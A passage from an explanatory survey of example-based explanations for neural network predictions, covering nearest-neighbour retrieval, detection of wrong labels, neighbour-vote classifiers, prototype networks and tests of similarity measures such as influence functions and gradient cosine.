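Negation caused a new error in another pair, in whose hypothesis one man has dressed up for a night out and the other has not. BERT predicted the correct label, neutral, after training on the original pairs, but predicted contradiction after training on the combined data. All four nearest training pairs now had "not" in the hypothesis, and three of them were contradictions. LIME also gave "not" the most weight.

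In this case, Rajani and colleagues looked beyond the single example and found that BERT's accuracy on entailments containing a negation was 10% lower after training on the combined data. They also reported a frequency for the "not" pattern of about 37% in the original training data and 60% in the combined data, but they don't make clear whether "pattern" means the word alone or the word together with the label "contradiction".

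Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found the same problem independently. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, so if editors rely on it, they strengthen the association between negation and contradiction that they should be weakening. In their tests, models trained on counterfactual data correctly labelled 55.7% of MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

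Rajani and colleagues write that counterfactual data reduces the effect of word overlap, but Joshi and He found that entailments made up an even larger share of high-overlap pairs in the counterfactual data than in the ordinary data. Models trained on either kind of data labelled fewer than 10% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly.

In both of Rajani and colleagues' examples, a person had to notice what the neighbours had in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) makes this easier by highlighting the words in the retrieved training examples that mattered for the prediction. In a small user study, this helped practitioners find a planted spurious pattern more than the other methods did.

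### Finding wrong labels

One of the four neighbours with "not" in the hypothesis was obviously mislabelled. Its label was entailment, although its hypothesis contradicts its premise, which describes people looking under microscopes. To test how reliably neighbours reveal such mistakes, Rajani and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a training set of 1,666 SNLI pairs and fine-tuned BERT on it. For each pair in a separate development set, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training pair. If the two differed, they marked the training pair as possibly mislabelled.

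Of the suspects on the list, 84% were mislabelled (precision), and the list contained 73% of all the wrong labels (recall). The data had about 167 wrong labels, so these rates imply a list of around 145 suspects, 122 of them mislabelled.

A common alternative is to check the training pairs with the highest loss first, since a wrong label should be hard for the model to predict. Finding as many of the wrong labels this way would require checking about 65% of the training data, compared with 73% in random order. Ranking by loss was barely better than chance, probably because BERT had memorised most of the wrong labels.

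Memorisation can also make neighbours nearly useless. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B on text datasets in which about 38% to 40% of the labels were wrong. To find the wrong labels, they checked whether each training example's label agreed with those of its ten nearest neighbours. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random wrong label is rated more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The neighbour vote averaged 0.534 over nine combinations of model and dataset, while a score based on how each example would change the model's weights averaged 0.723.

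Li and colleagues explain that, as a model fits a wrong label, it moves the example's embedding away from its true class and in among neighbours that share the wrong label. Their image experiments show this effect. With 39.4% of the labels wrong, the neighbour vote disagreed with 45.0% of the labels after two passes through the training data, but only 9.0% after forty.

Rajani and colleagues started their search from development pairs, which BERT had not trained on, so it could not have memorised wrong labels for them. They also changed far fewer labels. Either difference could explain why their search worked so much better. It seems safer to look for wrong labels early in training, before the model has memorised them.

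### Removing neighbours and retraining

Rajani and colleagues tested whether the training pairs that their search retrieved had influenced the model. They counted how often each of the 1,666 SNLI training pairs appeared among the 16 nearest neighbours, removed the 10% that appeared most often and fine-tuned BERT again from the start. Averaged over three random seeds, performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number of random pairs. When they raised the share removed to 30%, performance fell by a further 6% for the most-retrieved pairs and 4% for random ones.

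This shows that some training pairs matter much more than others for overall performance, and that counting retrievals helps find them. The advantage over random removal was greatest for the first 10%, which suggests that the most influential pairs are a fairly small group. That would help someone decide which labels to check first. However, with only three seeds and no reported spread, the smaller difference at 30% could partly be chance. The most-retrieved pairs might also have had a different mix of labels from the random ones, so some of the damage could have come from unbalancing the training data.

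Rajani and colleagues also conclude that a prediction for a specific test example is "highly correlated with its neighboring examples in training set", but their experiment doesn't establish this. They removed the same training pairs for every test example and measured overall performance, so they can't tell whether the predictions that changed were for examples whose own neighbours had been removed. Testing an explanation of one prediction requires removing the neighbours of that input.

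Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 50 test examples from each of two datasets, SST (film reviews) and MNLI. For each example, they removed the 50 or 500 nearest training examples and retrained BERT. They then measured the average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class.

| Training examples removed | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
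| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Nearest by cosine similarity | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |

Removing 500 neighbours had a large effect on both datasets. Removing 50 had a much smaller effect, and for film reviews with Euclidean distance it was no greater than that of random removal. An explanation usually shows a handful of neighbours, so even 50 is far more than a person would see. The 500 nearest neighbours probably mostly share the predicted label, so some of the effect may come from removing so many examples with that label, regardless of how similar they are to the input.

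In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) removed fewer training examples and used image classifiers. They took out between one and 20 of an image's nearest neighbours and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, removing one neighbour changed 21.2% of the predictions, and removing 20 changed 19.5%. If the neighbours had been responsible for the predictions, removing more of them should have changed more predictions. Retraining can change some predictions even with identical data, and the paper doesn't report a comparison in which nothing was removed, so much of the 21.2% may be ordinary variation between training runs.

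They suggest that the rest of the training data usually contains enough information to make up for the missing images. If so, many predictions aren't due to any small set of training examples, and a list of the nearest four can't fully explain them, however well the search works.

### Measuring the importance of a word by its effect on the neighbours

Neighbours can also help show which words a prediction depends on. A simple way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how much the model's confidence (the softmax probability of the predicted class) falls. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) argue that confidence is too unreliable for this, because neural networks can be highly confident about images of noise and meaningless text. If confidence can stay high when an input contains no useful information, a small change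 after deleting a word is weak evidence of that word's importance.

Correcting the confidence to match the model's accuracy on average didn't help. The correction lowers the confidence for both the full sentence and the shortened one, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

Instead, they used DkNN and measured the share of neighbours, over all layers, that belong to the predicted class:

importance of a word = agreement for the full sentence − agreement without the word

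In one of their networks, they searched for 75 neighbours in each of five layers, or 375 in total. Suppose 330 of these agree with the prediction for a full sentence, and 255 agree after the word "talented" is deleted. Agreement falls from 0.88 to 0.68, so the importance of "talented" is 0.20.

On film reviews averaging about 20 words, this method highlighted 3.65 words per review, while the confidence-based method highlighted 5.79. It also handled words whose meaning depends on context better. Wallace and colleagues made 66 positive examples with phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. Using confidence, "terribly" was nearly always the most negative word, with an average rank of 1.68. Using neighbour agreement, its average rank was 7.9.

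Earlier research had found that some words in SNLI are spuriously associated with a label. Neighbour agreement usually ranked these words as more important than confidence did. In contradictions, for example, the average rank of "no" was 2.53 with neighbour agreement and 5.74 with confidence, where 1 is the most important word in the sentence. "Nobody" ranked first every time with both methods.

These results show that the highlights are more plausible to people, but not that they are more faithful to how the network makes its predictions. A person knows that "terribly impressive" is praise, but the network might have treated "terribly" as negative, and then the highlight that looks wrong would be the accurate one. Neighbour agreement also describes the DkNN vote, which replaces the network's own final step. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on SNLI (81.0% and 81.2%), but they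 could still rely on different words.

The method may also highlight nothing when a review praises a film in four different ways, because deleting any one of the words of praise leaves the neighbours largely unchanged. Wallace and colleagues reported finding no neighbours that made sense to people for SST or SNLI. Two years later, Rajani and colleagues did find such neighbours for SNLI, using BERT instead of the older kinds of network. Whether the neighbours make sense to people may therefore depend on the model.

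### Similar examples in current language models

More recent work often states the limits of retrieval explicitly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with a built-in search for the training data whose representations are most similar to that of the model's output. The paper labels this "Similarity not causation" and does not claim that the retrieved data influenced the output.

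*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives a reason for such caution. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, then ranked training documents in several ways. Rankings based on the models' internal embeddings agreed poorly with rankings based on gradients, which estimate how training on a document would affect the output. Their tasks involved generating text, and they note that the results might differ for classification.

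Current language models can often classify a new text without fine-tuning if the prompt includes a few labelled examples. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compares models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a nearest-neighbour classifier given the same ten examples. The language models behaved similarly to conventional classifiers when the examples were highly relevant to the new text. Examples in a prompt are much easier to test than training examples, because a user can delete one and rerun the model without retraining it.

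When a task has many labels, a system can retrieve similar examples to narrow down the candidates. However, general-purpose embeddings may place two closely related labels far apart, so the search finds one and misses the other. Retrieving more examples recovers some of the missing labels but adds irrelevant ones. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) addresses this by running the classifier on its training examples and counting how often it confuses each pair of labels. If the search retrieves one label of a commonly confused pair, the system adds the other. It also gives the model extra information on how to tell the two apart, because listing both labels isn't enough for it to choose correctly.

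## Classifying by a vote of similar examples

Rajani and colleagues let the nearest training sentences overrule a language model only when its confidence was low. Otherwise the neighbours accompanied a label that the model had produced without them. A more radical design uses the network to compute embeddings but replaces its final step with a vote among the nearest training examples.

The examples in the vote alone determine the label. If seven of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are cats and three are dogs, the label is cat because of those seven. Anyone can check this by deleting some of the cats from the stored examples and repeating the vote. The equivalent check on an ordinary network requires retraining. DkNN also classifies by vote, but with 75 neighbours per layer it returns far more examples than a person would look at.

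### What the vote leaves unexplained

The vote doesn't explain why the network placed those seven cats close to the photograph. Their positions depend on the network's weights, which the whole training set, including the dogs and horses, helped to determine. Deleting a cat from the stored examples removes its vote but not its effect on the weights.

A vote also explains only its own result, which may differ from the original network's. Two classifiers that each label 90% of inputs correctly can still disagree on up to 20% of them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often such a vote agrees with TabICL, a model that classifies the rows of a table. Over 49 datasets, a vote of the five nearest neighbours at the last layer gave the same label as the model 93.6% of the time. Even a vote based on the original table entries agreed with the model 81.7% of the time,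 presumably because many rows are easy to classify by any method.

It's also hard to say which features of the input decided a vote. Many explanation methods calculate how the class score responds to a tiny change in each feature. But a vote changes only when one neighbour replaces another, and a tiny change is usually too small to cause that, so these methods have nothing to measure. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) gets around this by rewriting the nearest-neighbour classifier as a three-layer network that makes the same decisions. If the vote uses embeddings, the explanation then has to continue back through the network that produced them to reach the pixels.

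### Twenty layers to choose from

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of the vote, which they call EBE-DNN. They trained separate copies of ResNet18, a small ResNet, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). They froze each network's weights and searched for neighbours by cosine similarity, as DkNN does, but at one layer at a time. The most common label among the k nearest training images became the prediction.

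Each of the k neighbours has a weight of 1/k, and all other training images have a weight of 0. If k = 10 and seven of the neighbours are labelled "cat", that label gets a total weight of 0.7. Dong and colleagues call this set of weights an example attribution.

They repeated the test for each of the network's 20 convolutional layers and found that the choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the choice of k. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the vote was often more accurate than the network itself, and it was most accurate with the middle layers. This surprised them, since the deepest layers usually separate the classes best. They report improvements on Fashion-MNIST for "layers 9 and below", which probably means layer 9 and deeper, because elsewhere they call the shallowest layers the top ones.

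On CIFAR-10, the vote at layers 16 and 19 was about as accurate as the network. At layer 15 the vote's accuracy dropped sharply, and the neighbours of an example image came from several classes. Dong and colleagues suggest that the embeddings at layer 15 generalise across classes, but this does little to explain the result.

The design of ResNets may explain the drop. A ResNet18 groups most of its layers into blocks of two, and adds the block's input to the output of the second layer. Judging by the positions of the layers that shrink the image, layer 15 seems to be the second layer of a block, so its output is only a correction to the block's input. Layers 16 and 19 seem to be first layers, which receive the complete sum. If so, the drop has little to do with depth, and a vote based on the sums should remove it.

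The middle layers aren't always best. In TabICL, the vote's accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, from 82.7% at the first layer to 85.7% at the last. Someone using EBE-DNN on a new task therefore has to try several layers, ideally on separate validation data. Dong and colleagues compared the layers on the test images, so the accuracy of their best layer is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new images.

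Whether the vote helps also depends on the stage of training. *GraphNNK* (2026) replaced the final classifier of a network for chemical compounds with a weighted vote of neighbours. This raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7% after 90 passes through the training data, but with the network's final weights the vote was generally worse than the classifier.

### From the colour of a car to its category

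Dong and colleagues also looked at how the neighbours of one CIFAR-10 photograph, of a blue car on a white background, changed with depth. At the first three layers, many neighbours shared these colours but were not shaped much like the car. At layers 7, 9 and 14, more of them had a similar bonnet, similarly placed headlights and visible tyres. At layers 18 to 20, the nearest images still resembled the car, but some of the more distant neighbours had little in common with it beyond being vehicles with wheels.

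This makes it hard to choose which layer's neighbours to show as an explanation. Middle layers tend to return visibly similar images, while the deepest layers are closer to the network's decision. A car returned at layer 20 may look dissimilar because the network has discarded differences that don't help tell cars from other classes, so it isn't necessarily a bad neighbour.

For a photograph of a cat, the ten neighbours at layer 14 had triangular ears and round faces, and most had white fur around the mouth or chest. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on the ears and faces, but these features, like the balls in the basketball pictures, may only be typical of the class. As future work, they propose combining the neighbours with a method that measures how important each part of the image is.

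### Learning which examples count

EBE-DNN uses embeddings that the network learned for a different final step. It also treats every entry of the embedding and every neighbour as equally important. NN-kNN instead learns all of these together. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, describe the current version, which classifies an input as follows:

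1. Draw a sample of training examples, called cases, from every class.
2. Compute the embeddings of the input and the cases.
3. For each case, measure the difference from the input in each entry of the embedding, multiply it by a learned weight and add up the results.
4. Convert this distance to an activation between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply each activation by the case's own learned weight, and add up the products for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

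The activation of case c is

aₖ = s(r − (w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ)), with k = c

where δ₁ to δₙ are the differences, w₁ to wₙ their weights for this case, r a radius that the case also learns, and s an S-shaped function. An identical input gives an activation close to 1, and an input beyond the radius gives one close to 0. Suppose the radius is 4, the differences are 1 and 2, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The distance is 2, so the case is active. At a distance of 10 it would contribute almost nothing.

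Because of the radius, an input far from every case activates hardly any of them, instead of always having k neighbours. The smooth function also makes training possible, because a small change to a weight or radius produces a small change in the class totals. The method uses k only to set the radius's starting value, which is the average distance from a case to its k-th nearest neighbour.

The first version of NN-kNN, from 2024, compared each input with every stored case and measured distance on raw features. The new version removes these limits by sampling cases and adding embedding layers. The first version also used either one set of feature weights for all cases, which can miss local patterns, or a separate set for each case, which can fit individual examples too closely. With 50,000 cases and 128 features, separate sets require 6.4 million weights. The new version learns a few shared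 sets and lets each case mix them in its own proportions. Four shared sets require 512 weights, plus 200,000 mixing coefficients.

An artificial dataset called Zebra (b) shows the benefit of using several shared sets of weights. Its points form stripes that alternate between two classes. Only the horizontal position matters for some points, and only the vertical position for the rest. An ordinary network labelled 67.3% of points correctly, while NN-kNN reached 76.4% with one set of weights and 93.2% with four. One of the four sets ignored the horizontal position and another ignored the vertical. The first version reached 96.8%, so sharing weights lowers accuracy when local patterns differ this much.

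### How much accuracy the learned vote adds

Ye and colleagues also tested NN-kNN on photographs and film reviews. The film reviews came from SST-2, which has two labels, positive and negative, and SST-5, which has five grades from very negative to very positive.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SST-2 | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.9% | 87.5% | 77.6% | 37.6% |
| Plain vote on that network's embeddings | 64.7% | 86.9% | 78.2% | 35.2% |
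| NN-kNN on that network's embeddings | 58.5% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 36.3% |
| NN-kNN trained together with its embeddings | 68.8% | 86.7% | 76.3% | 36.8% |

NN-kNN came within about a percentage point of the ordinary network on all four datasets when it learned its own embeddings. It did much better than the plain vote, which needs no extra training, only on CIFAR-10. On the ordinary network's fixed image embeddings, NN-kNN did far worse than the plain vote. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to sampling, because NN-kNN used only 500 cases for each input while the plain vote could use all the training examples.

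The image networks had only two convolutional layers, so these results don't show whether NN-kNN could match a strong classifier, such as the network Huang and colleagues used, which reached 93.9% on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on the test data stopped improving, and they report the best of several settings for NN-kNN. Both choices make the figures look better than they would on new data, and the second mainly favours NN-kNN.

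NN-kNN's explanations can also leave out the examples that decided a label. It correctly graded the review "I loved looking at this movie" as positive. The two cases displayed were "I loved this film", graded very positive, with an activation of 0.47, and a negative review with an activation of 0.17. Neither has the predicted grade, so weaker cases that weren't shown must have decided the result together. A complete explanation would have to include them, or at least show how much each class received in total.

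On CIFAR-10, the 500 sampled cases are only 1% of the training images, so a much better match may exist among the images left out. Ye and colleagues plan a formal test of how interpretable the results are, but their paper gives only examples.

### A network with an output for every training image

A provenance network learns to identify a training example without searching through stored embeddings. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) describes one design with a single branch and another with two. The single-branch network has one output for every training image, so a network for MNIST has 60,000 outputs instead of ten. It classifies a new image by returning the label of the training image with the highest score.

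Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden layer, like a class score in an ordinary network. The network learns a list of weights for every training image and takes the dot product of that list and the new embedding. This uses a lot of memory. With 2,048 entries and 60,000 images, the last layer alone has about 123 million weights.

If the network trains only to recognise each image individually, it memorises the training set but classifies new images poorly. So Kayyam and colleagues sometimes replace the correct answer during training with a random image of the same class. The share of answers replaced, α, controls how much the network memorises. At α = 0 it tries to identify every image exactly, while at α = 1 it never trains on an image's own identity and learns only the class.

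| Dataset | Single branch, α = 0 | Single branch, α = 0.5 | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 17.0% | 37.1% |

These figures are the share of test images classified correctly. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, but they are split among 100 classes. On both datasets, the single-branch network is much less accurate than the two-branch one, even at α = 0.5.

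The two-branch network avoids the conflict by using one branch to predict the class and the other to select a training image. But the selected image no longer determines the class, so it only accompanies the prediction as an explanation. In one version, the second branch selects only images from the predicted class, so its choice can never indicate doubt about the prediction. In another, it can select any image, and the two branches often disagree. In the best such test on Fashion-MNIST, the first branch classified 91.4% of the test images correctly, but the second selected an image of the right class for only 63.5%. The network therefore paired a correct prediction with a training image from a different class for at least 27.9% of the test images.

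Kayyam and colleagues report that the networks often identify more than 98% of training images correctly, which measures how well the networks have memorised those images. A new image has no correct match in the training set, so a high score doesn't show that the training image named for it had any particular influence on the prediction.

### Comparing contributions to the prediction

*NObSP* keeps the network's own classifier. For an image classifier, it estimates how much each entry of the last hidden layer contributes to the score of the predicted class, then searches for training images with similar contributions. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* multiplies each entry by its weight, which can count overlapping information more than once, so *NObSP* corrects for the overlap.

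The paper tested the method on TinyImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes. It defines purity as the share of an image's neighbours that have the predicted class. Among the eight nearest training images, average purity rose from 0.654 with ordinary embeddings to 0.713 with contributions, and the median rose from 0.875 to 1. However, the paper discusses these results as if it had counted neighbours with the true class. If it did count the predicted class, part of the gain would be expected, because the method calculates the contributions for that class. The average distance to the neighbours also fell by more than half, but this may only mean that contributions lie closer together in general.

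The contributions can filter out irrelevant similarities. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of a camel. The four nearest images by contribution were all camels, while the nearest by ordinary embedding included African elephants in similar surroundings.

The same filtering can hide a mistake. The network classified a picket fence as a space heater with a confidence of 0.90, apparently because the slats looked like a heater's grille. The four nearest images by contribution were all space heaters. With ordinary embeddings, two of the four were picket fences, so a person would have seen that something was wrong. The heaters may explain the prediction more faithfully, but they are less useful for judging whether it's right. Showing both sets of neighbours would reveal the disagreement.

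### Comparing parts of an image

Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built one called ProtoPNet and tested it on 200 species of bird. It learns ten prototypes per species, each the embedding of a patch from a training image, such as a sparrow's head. For a new photograph, it finds the patch closest to each prototype, turns the distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for the head of that species scored 3.954, and the best match for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) uses k-means to add prototypes to a trained network, and reports no loss of accuracy when the prototypes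 replace the final classifier.

The main objection is that patches with similar embeddings need not look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, although it still predicted the right species. In a more realistic test, they compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. Similarity scores for those species dropped sharply when the test image was uncompressed, even though the compressed and uncompressed versions looked nearly identical. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but people couldn't tell this from the matching patches. Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototypes, and they found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but somewhat reduces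 accuracy. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several patches for each prototype so people can see what they have in common, such as a shade of blue. This makes visible similarities easier to name, but it wouldn't help with compression traces that people can't see.

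## Testing which similarity measure gives a sound explanation

The measure used to find similar training examples can change the explanation. For the misclassified picket fence, one measure returned only space heaters, while another also returned picket fences. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 measures in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* to find out which are suitable for explaining predictions. They set three minimum requirements and advise against measures that fail any of them, but they didn't try to show that any measure gives good explanations.

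Nine of the measures apply Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product to the raw input, its embedding at the last hidden layer, or its embeddings at all hidden layers joined end to end. The other five use gradients, which also depend on the examples' labels.

### Gradients and influence functions

The gradient of an example lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss on that example rises as the weight increases. If two examples have similar gradients, training on either changes the network in much the same way.

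A new input has no label, so Hanawa and colleagues compute its loss with the class that the network predicted. If g is the gradient of the input and g′ that of a training example, the two simplest measures are

gradient dot product = g · g′

gradient cosine = cos(g, g′)

The dot product estimates how much a small training step on the training example would lower the loss on the input.

The effect that influence functions estimate is the loss on the input after retraining without a training example, minus the current loss. Koh and Liang showed in 2017 how to approximate it for neural networks without retraining. Apart from a constant factor,

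influence ≈ g · H⁻¹g′

H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the training loss with respect to each weight changes as any of the weights changes. In a network with a single weight, H is the curvature of the training loss, and the influence is gg′/H. Where the loss curve is flat, H is small, and removing one example has a large influence because the weight can move a long way without much effect on the loss for the other examples.

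In a real network, H has one row and one column for each weight. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing it for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, so programs approximate the product H⁻¹g′ without storing H. The remaining two of the 14 measures are variants of this formula. Relative influence turns it into a cosine, and the Fisher kernel replaces H with a related matrix.

### Three minimum requirements

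The model randomisation test checks whether a similarity measure is faithful to the network. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples by their similarity to an input, first using a trained network and then using one of the same design with random weights. The two networks process inputs differently, so a measure that reflects the network should produce different rankings. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Cosine similarity between raw pixels always gets 1 because it doesn't use the network.

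A measure with a high correlation is not faithful, but a low correlation doesn't prove that a measure is faithful, because ordering the training examples at random would also give a correlation of about 0.

The identical class test checks whether a similarity measure gives plausible explanations. A measure passes for a given input if the most similar training example has the class that the network predicted for that input. A measure that fails might, for example, explain a prediction of "cat" by presenting a photograph of a dog as the most similar training example.

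The identical subclass test also concerns plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues merged the classes of a dataset into two groups and trained the network only to tell the groups apart. One group might contain cats, frogs and ships. A measure passes for a correctly classified cat if the most similar training example is another cat rather than, say, a frog. They merged the classes at random so that no measure would benefit from fitting a natural division, such as animals and vehicles.

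They justify both plausibility tests with earlier research showing that people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They assume that a badly chosen example would look like a mistake, but they didn't test the explanations on users.

A measure can fail the subclass test and still be faithful. If the network has learned to treat cats and frogs alike, a frog accurately illustrates why it put a cat in that group. A measure that returned another cat would look more sensible but hide what the network had learned.

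### How the measures did

The tests covered two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two text datasets (questions and news articles) and two tabular datasets. For each dataset, Hanawa and colleagues trained at least one neural network and a logistic regression, which computes class scores directly from the input, without hidden layers. They trained each model ten times and used 500 test examples each time. Each score for the class and subclass tests is the average share of test examples that passed.

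| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
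| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

All three measures based on all hidden layers failed the randomisation test. On MNIST, their correlations between the trained and random networks were 0.78 to 0.80. Early layers with random weights probably preserve much of the similarity between the original images, so the rankings change little with training.

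Hanawa and colleagues set a generous pass mark, failing measures whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on any dataset. Cosine similarity at the last hidden layer passed, although its correlation was 0.24 on MNIST and 0.60 on one of the table datasets. The researchers expected unrelated rankings to give a correlation between −0.088 and 0.088. Gradient cosine passed much more convincingly, staying within that range on every dataset.

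The dot products and influence functions did badly on the class and subclass tests mainly because they favour training examples whose embeddings or gradients have large norms. On CIFAR-10, influence functions kept returning the same few images whatever the input. They returned an image of the predicted class about 10% of the time, the rate expected from random choice among ten classes.

Relative influence removes the effect of length and raised the average class score from 0.372 to 0.779, but it still scored only 0.12 with the small CIFAR-10 network. Length therefore can't be the only problem there, and the approximation of H may be another.

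These results count against using influence functions to find similar examples, which isn't their main purpose. Removing an oddly labelled dog image from the training set may change the prediction for a cat image more than removing any other image would. An influence function that returned the dog image would fail the class test even though it had correctly identified the most influential training image.

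### The label inside the gradient

Gradient cosine did best overall, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Part of its advantage comes from a factor that compares labels, which becomes visible when we restrict the gradient to the weights of the last layer. They derived this for logistic regression. The same derivation works for the last layer of a network, which is a logistic regression on the embedding h:

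1. Define the error r as a list with one entry per class. Each entry is the predicted probability of the class, minus 1 if the class is the label. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the label is the first class, the error is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1).
2. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the label. As the score zⱼ rises, the loss changes at the rate rⱼ.
3. Since zⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ, raising entry m of wⱼ raises the score at the rate hₘ. The loss therefore changes at the rate rⱼhₘ.
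4. The gradient consists of all these products, one for each pair of a class j and an embedding entry m. For two examples, the dot product of the gradients is the sum of rⱼhₘr′ⱼh′ₘ over all pairs, which factorises into (r · r′)(h · h′).
5. By the same argument, the length of each gradient is ‖r‖‖h‖. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) × cos(h, h′)

If we leave out the constants bⱼ, the cosine between two inputs' gradients at the last layer is the cosine between their embeddings multiplied by the cosine between their errors.

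Suppose an input has the error (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and a training example has the error (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the cosine of their embeddings is 0.9. The cosine of their errors is 0.09 / (0.245 × 0.374) ≈ 0.98, so the gradient cosine is about 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88. If the training example instead had the second class as its label and the error (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), the cosine of the errors would be −0.06 / (0.245 × 0.374) ≈ −0.65, and the gradient cosine would be about −0.59. The training example would fall from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, even though the embedding cosine would still be 0.9.

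The sign of r · r′ depends on the labels, because an error is negative only at its example's label. If two examples share a label, every product in r · r′ is positive or zero, but if their labels differ, the products at both labels are negative. With only two classes, the cosine between the errors is exactly 1 for examples with the same label and −1 for examples with different labels.

The identical class test is therefore nearly circular for gradient measures. It checks whether the training example's label matches the predicted class, and the measure already uses both to compute similarity. This helped greatly with a logistic regression model that classified only 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The cosine of the raw pixels, which serve as the embedding here, returned an image of the predicted class for 26% of the inputs. Gradient cosine did so for practically all of them, and the whole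 gain came from the cosine of the errors.

Embedding distances could get a perfect score just as easily if the search covered only training examples of the predicted class, as Papernot and McDaniel's search for basketball pictures did. But the distances would then give no warning of the network's mistakes.

The advantage also disappears when the network is accurate. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues tested a second network, MobileNetV2, which was 89% accurate. On the class test, cosine similarity at its last hidden layer scored 1.00 and gradient cosine scored 0.99. In a stricter version, which required all ten of the most similar training examples to have the predicted class, embeddings scored 0.98 and gradients 0.92.

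The subclass test is fairer to embeddings because the cats and frogs in a group share a label, so the measure has to tell them apart in some other way. Hanawa and colleagues confirm that the cosine of the errors alone did about as well as chance, and conclude that gradient cosine needs the entire gradient to work.

Gradient cosine scored 0.753 on this test and the last hidden layer 0.636, but these averages cover different models. The gradient cosine average includes the six logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers. Over the seven neural networks alone, gradient cosine averaged about 0.72, the cosine over all hidden layers 0.74, the last hidden layer 0.63 and raw inputs 0.64. The last hidden layer was no better than the raw inputs at finding the right subclass. This is consistent with how training tends to draw the members of a class together, since each class here was a mixture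 of subclasses.

These figures suggest that gradient cosine beats the last hidden layer on subclasses because it includes information from earlier layers, which embeddings also contain. The test was still hard for every measure on CIFAR-10. With MobileNetV2, gradient cosine found the right subclass for 54% of the images and the last hidden layer for 32%, compared with 20% for a random image from the right group.

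### Writing a class score as a sum over the training examples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, combine errors and embeddings in a different way. They prove that, under a condition on training, the score of class j for a new input is exactly a sum with one term for each of the n training examples:

zⱼ = α₁ⱼ(h₁ · h) + … + αₙⱼ(hₙ · h)

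Here h is the embedding of the new input, hᵢ is the embedding of training example i, and the weight αᵢⱼ measures how much example i counts towards class j.

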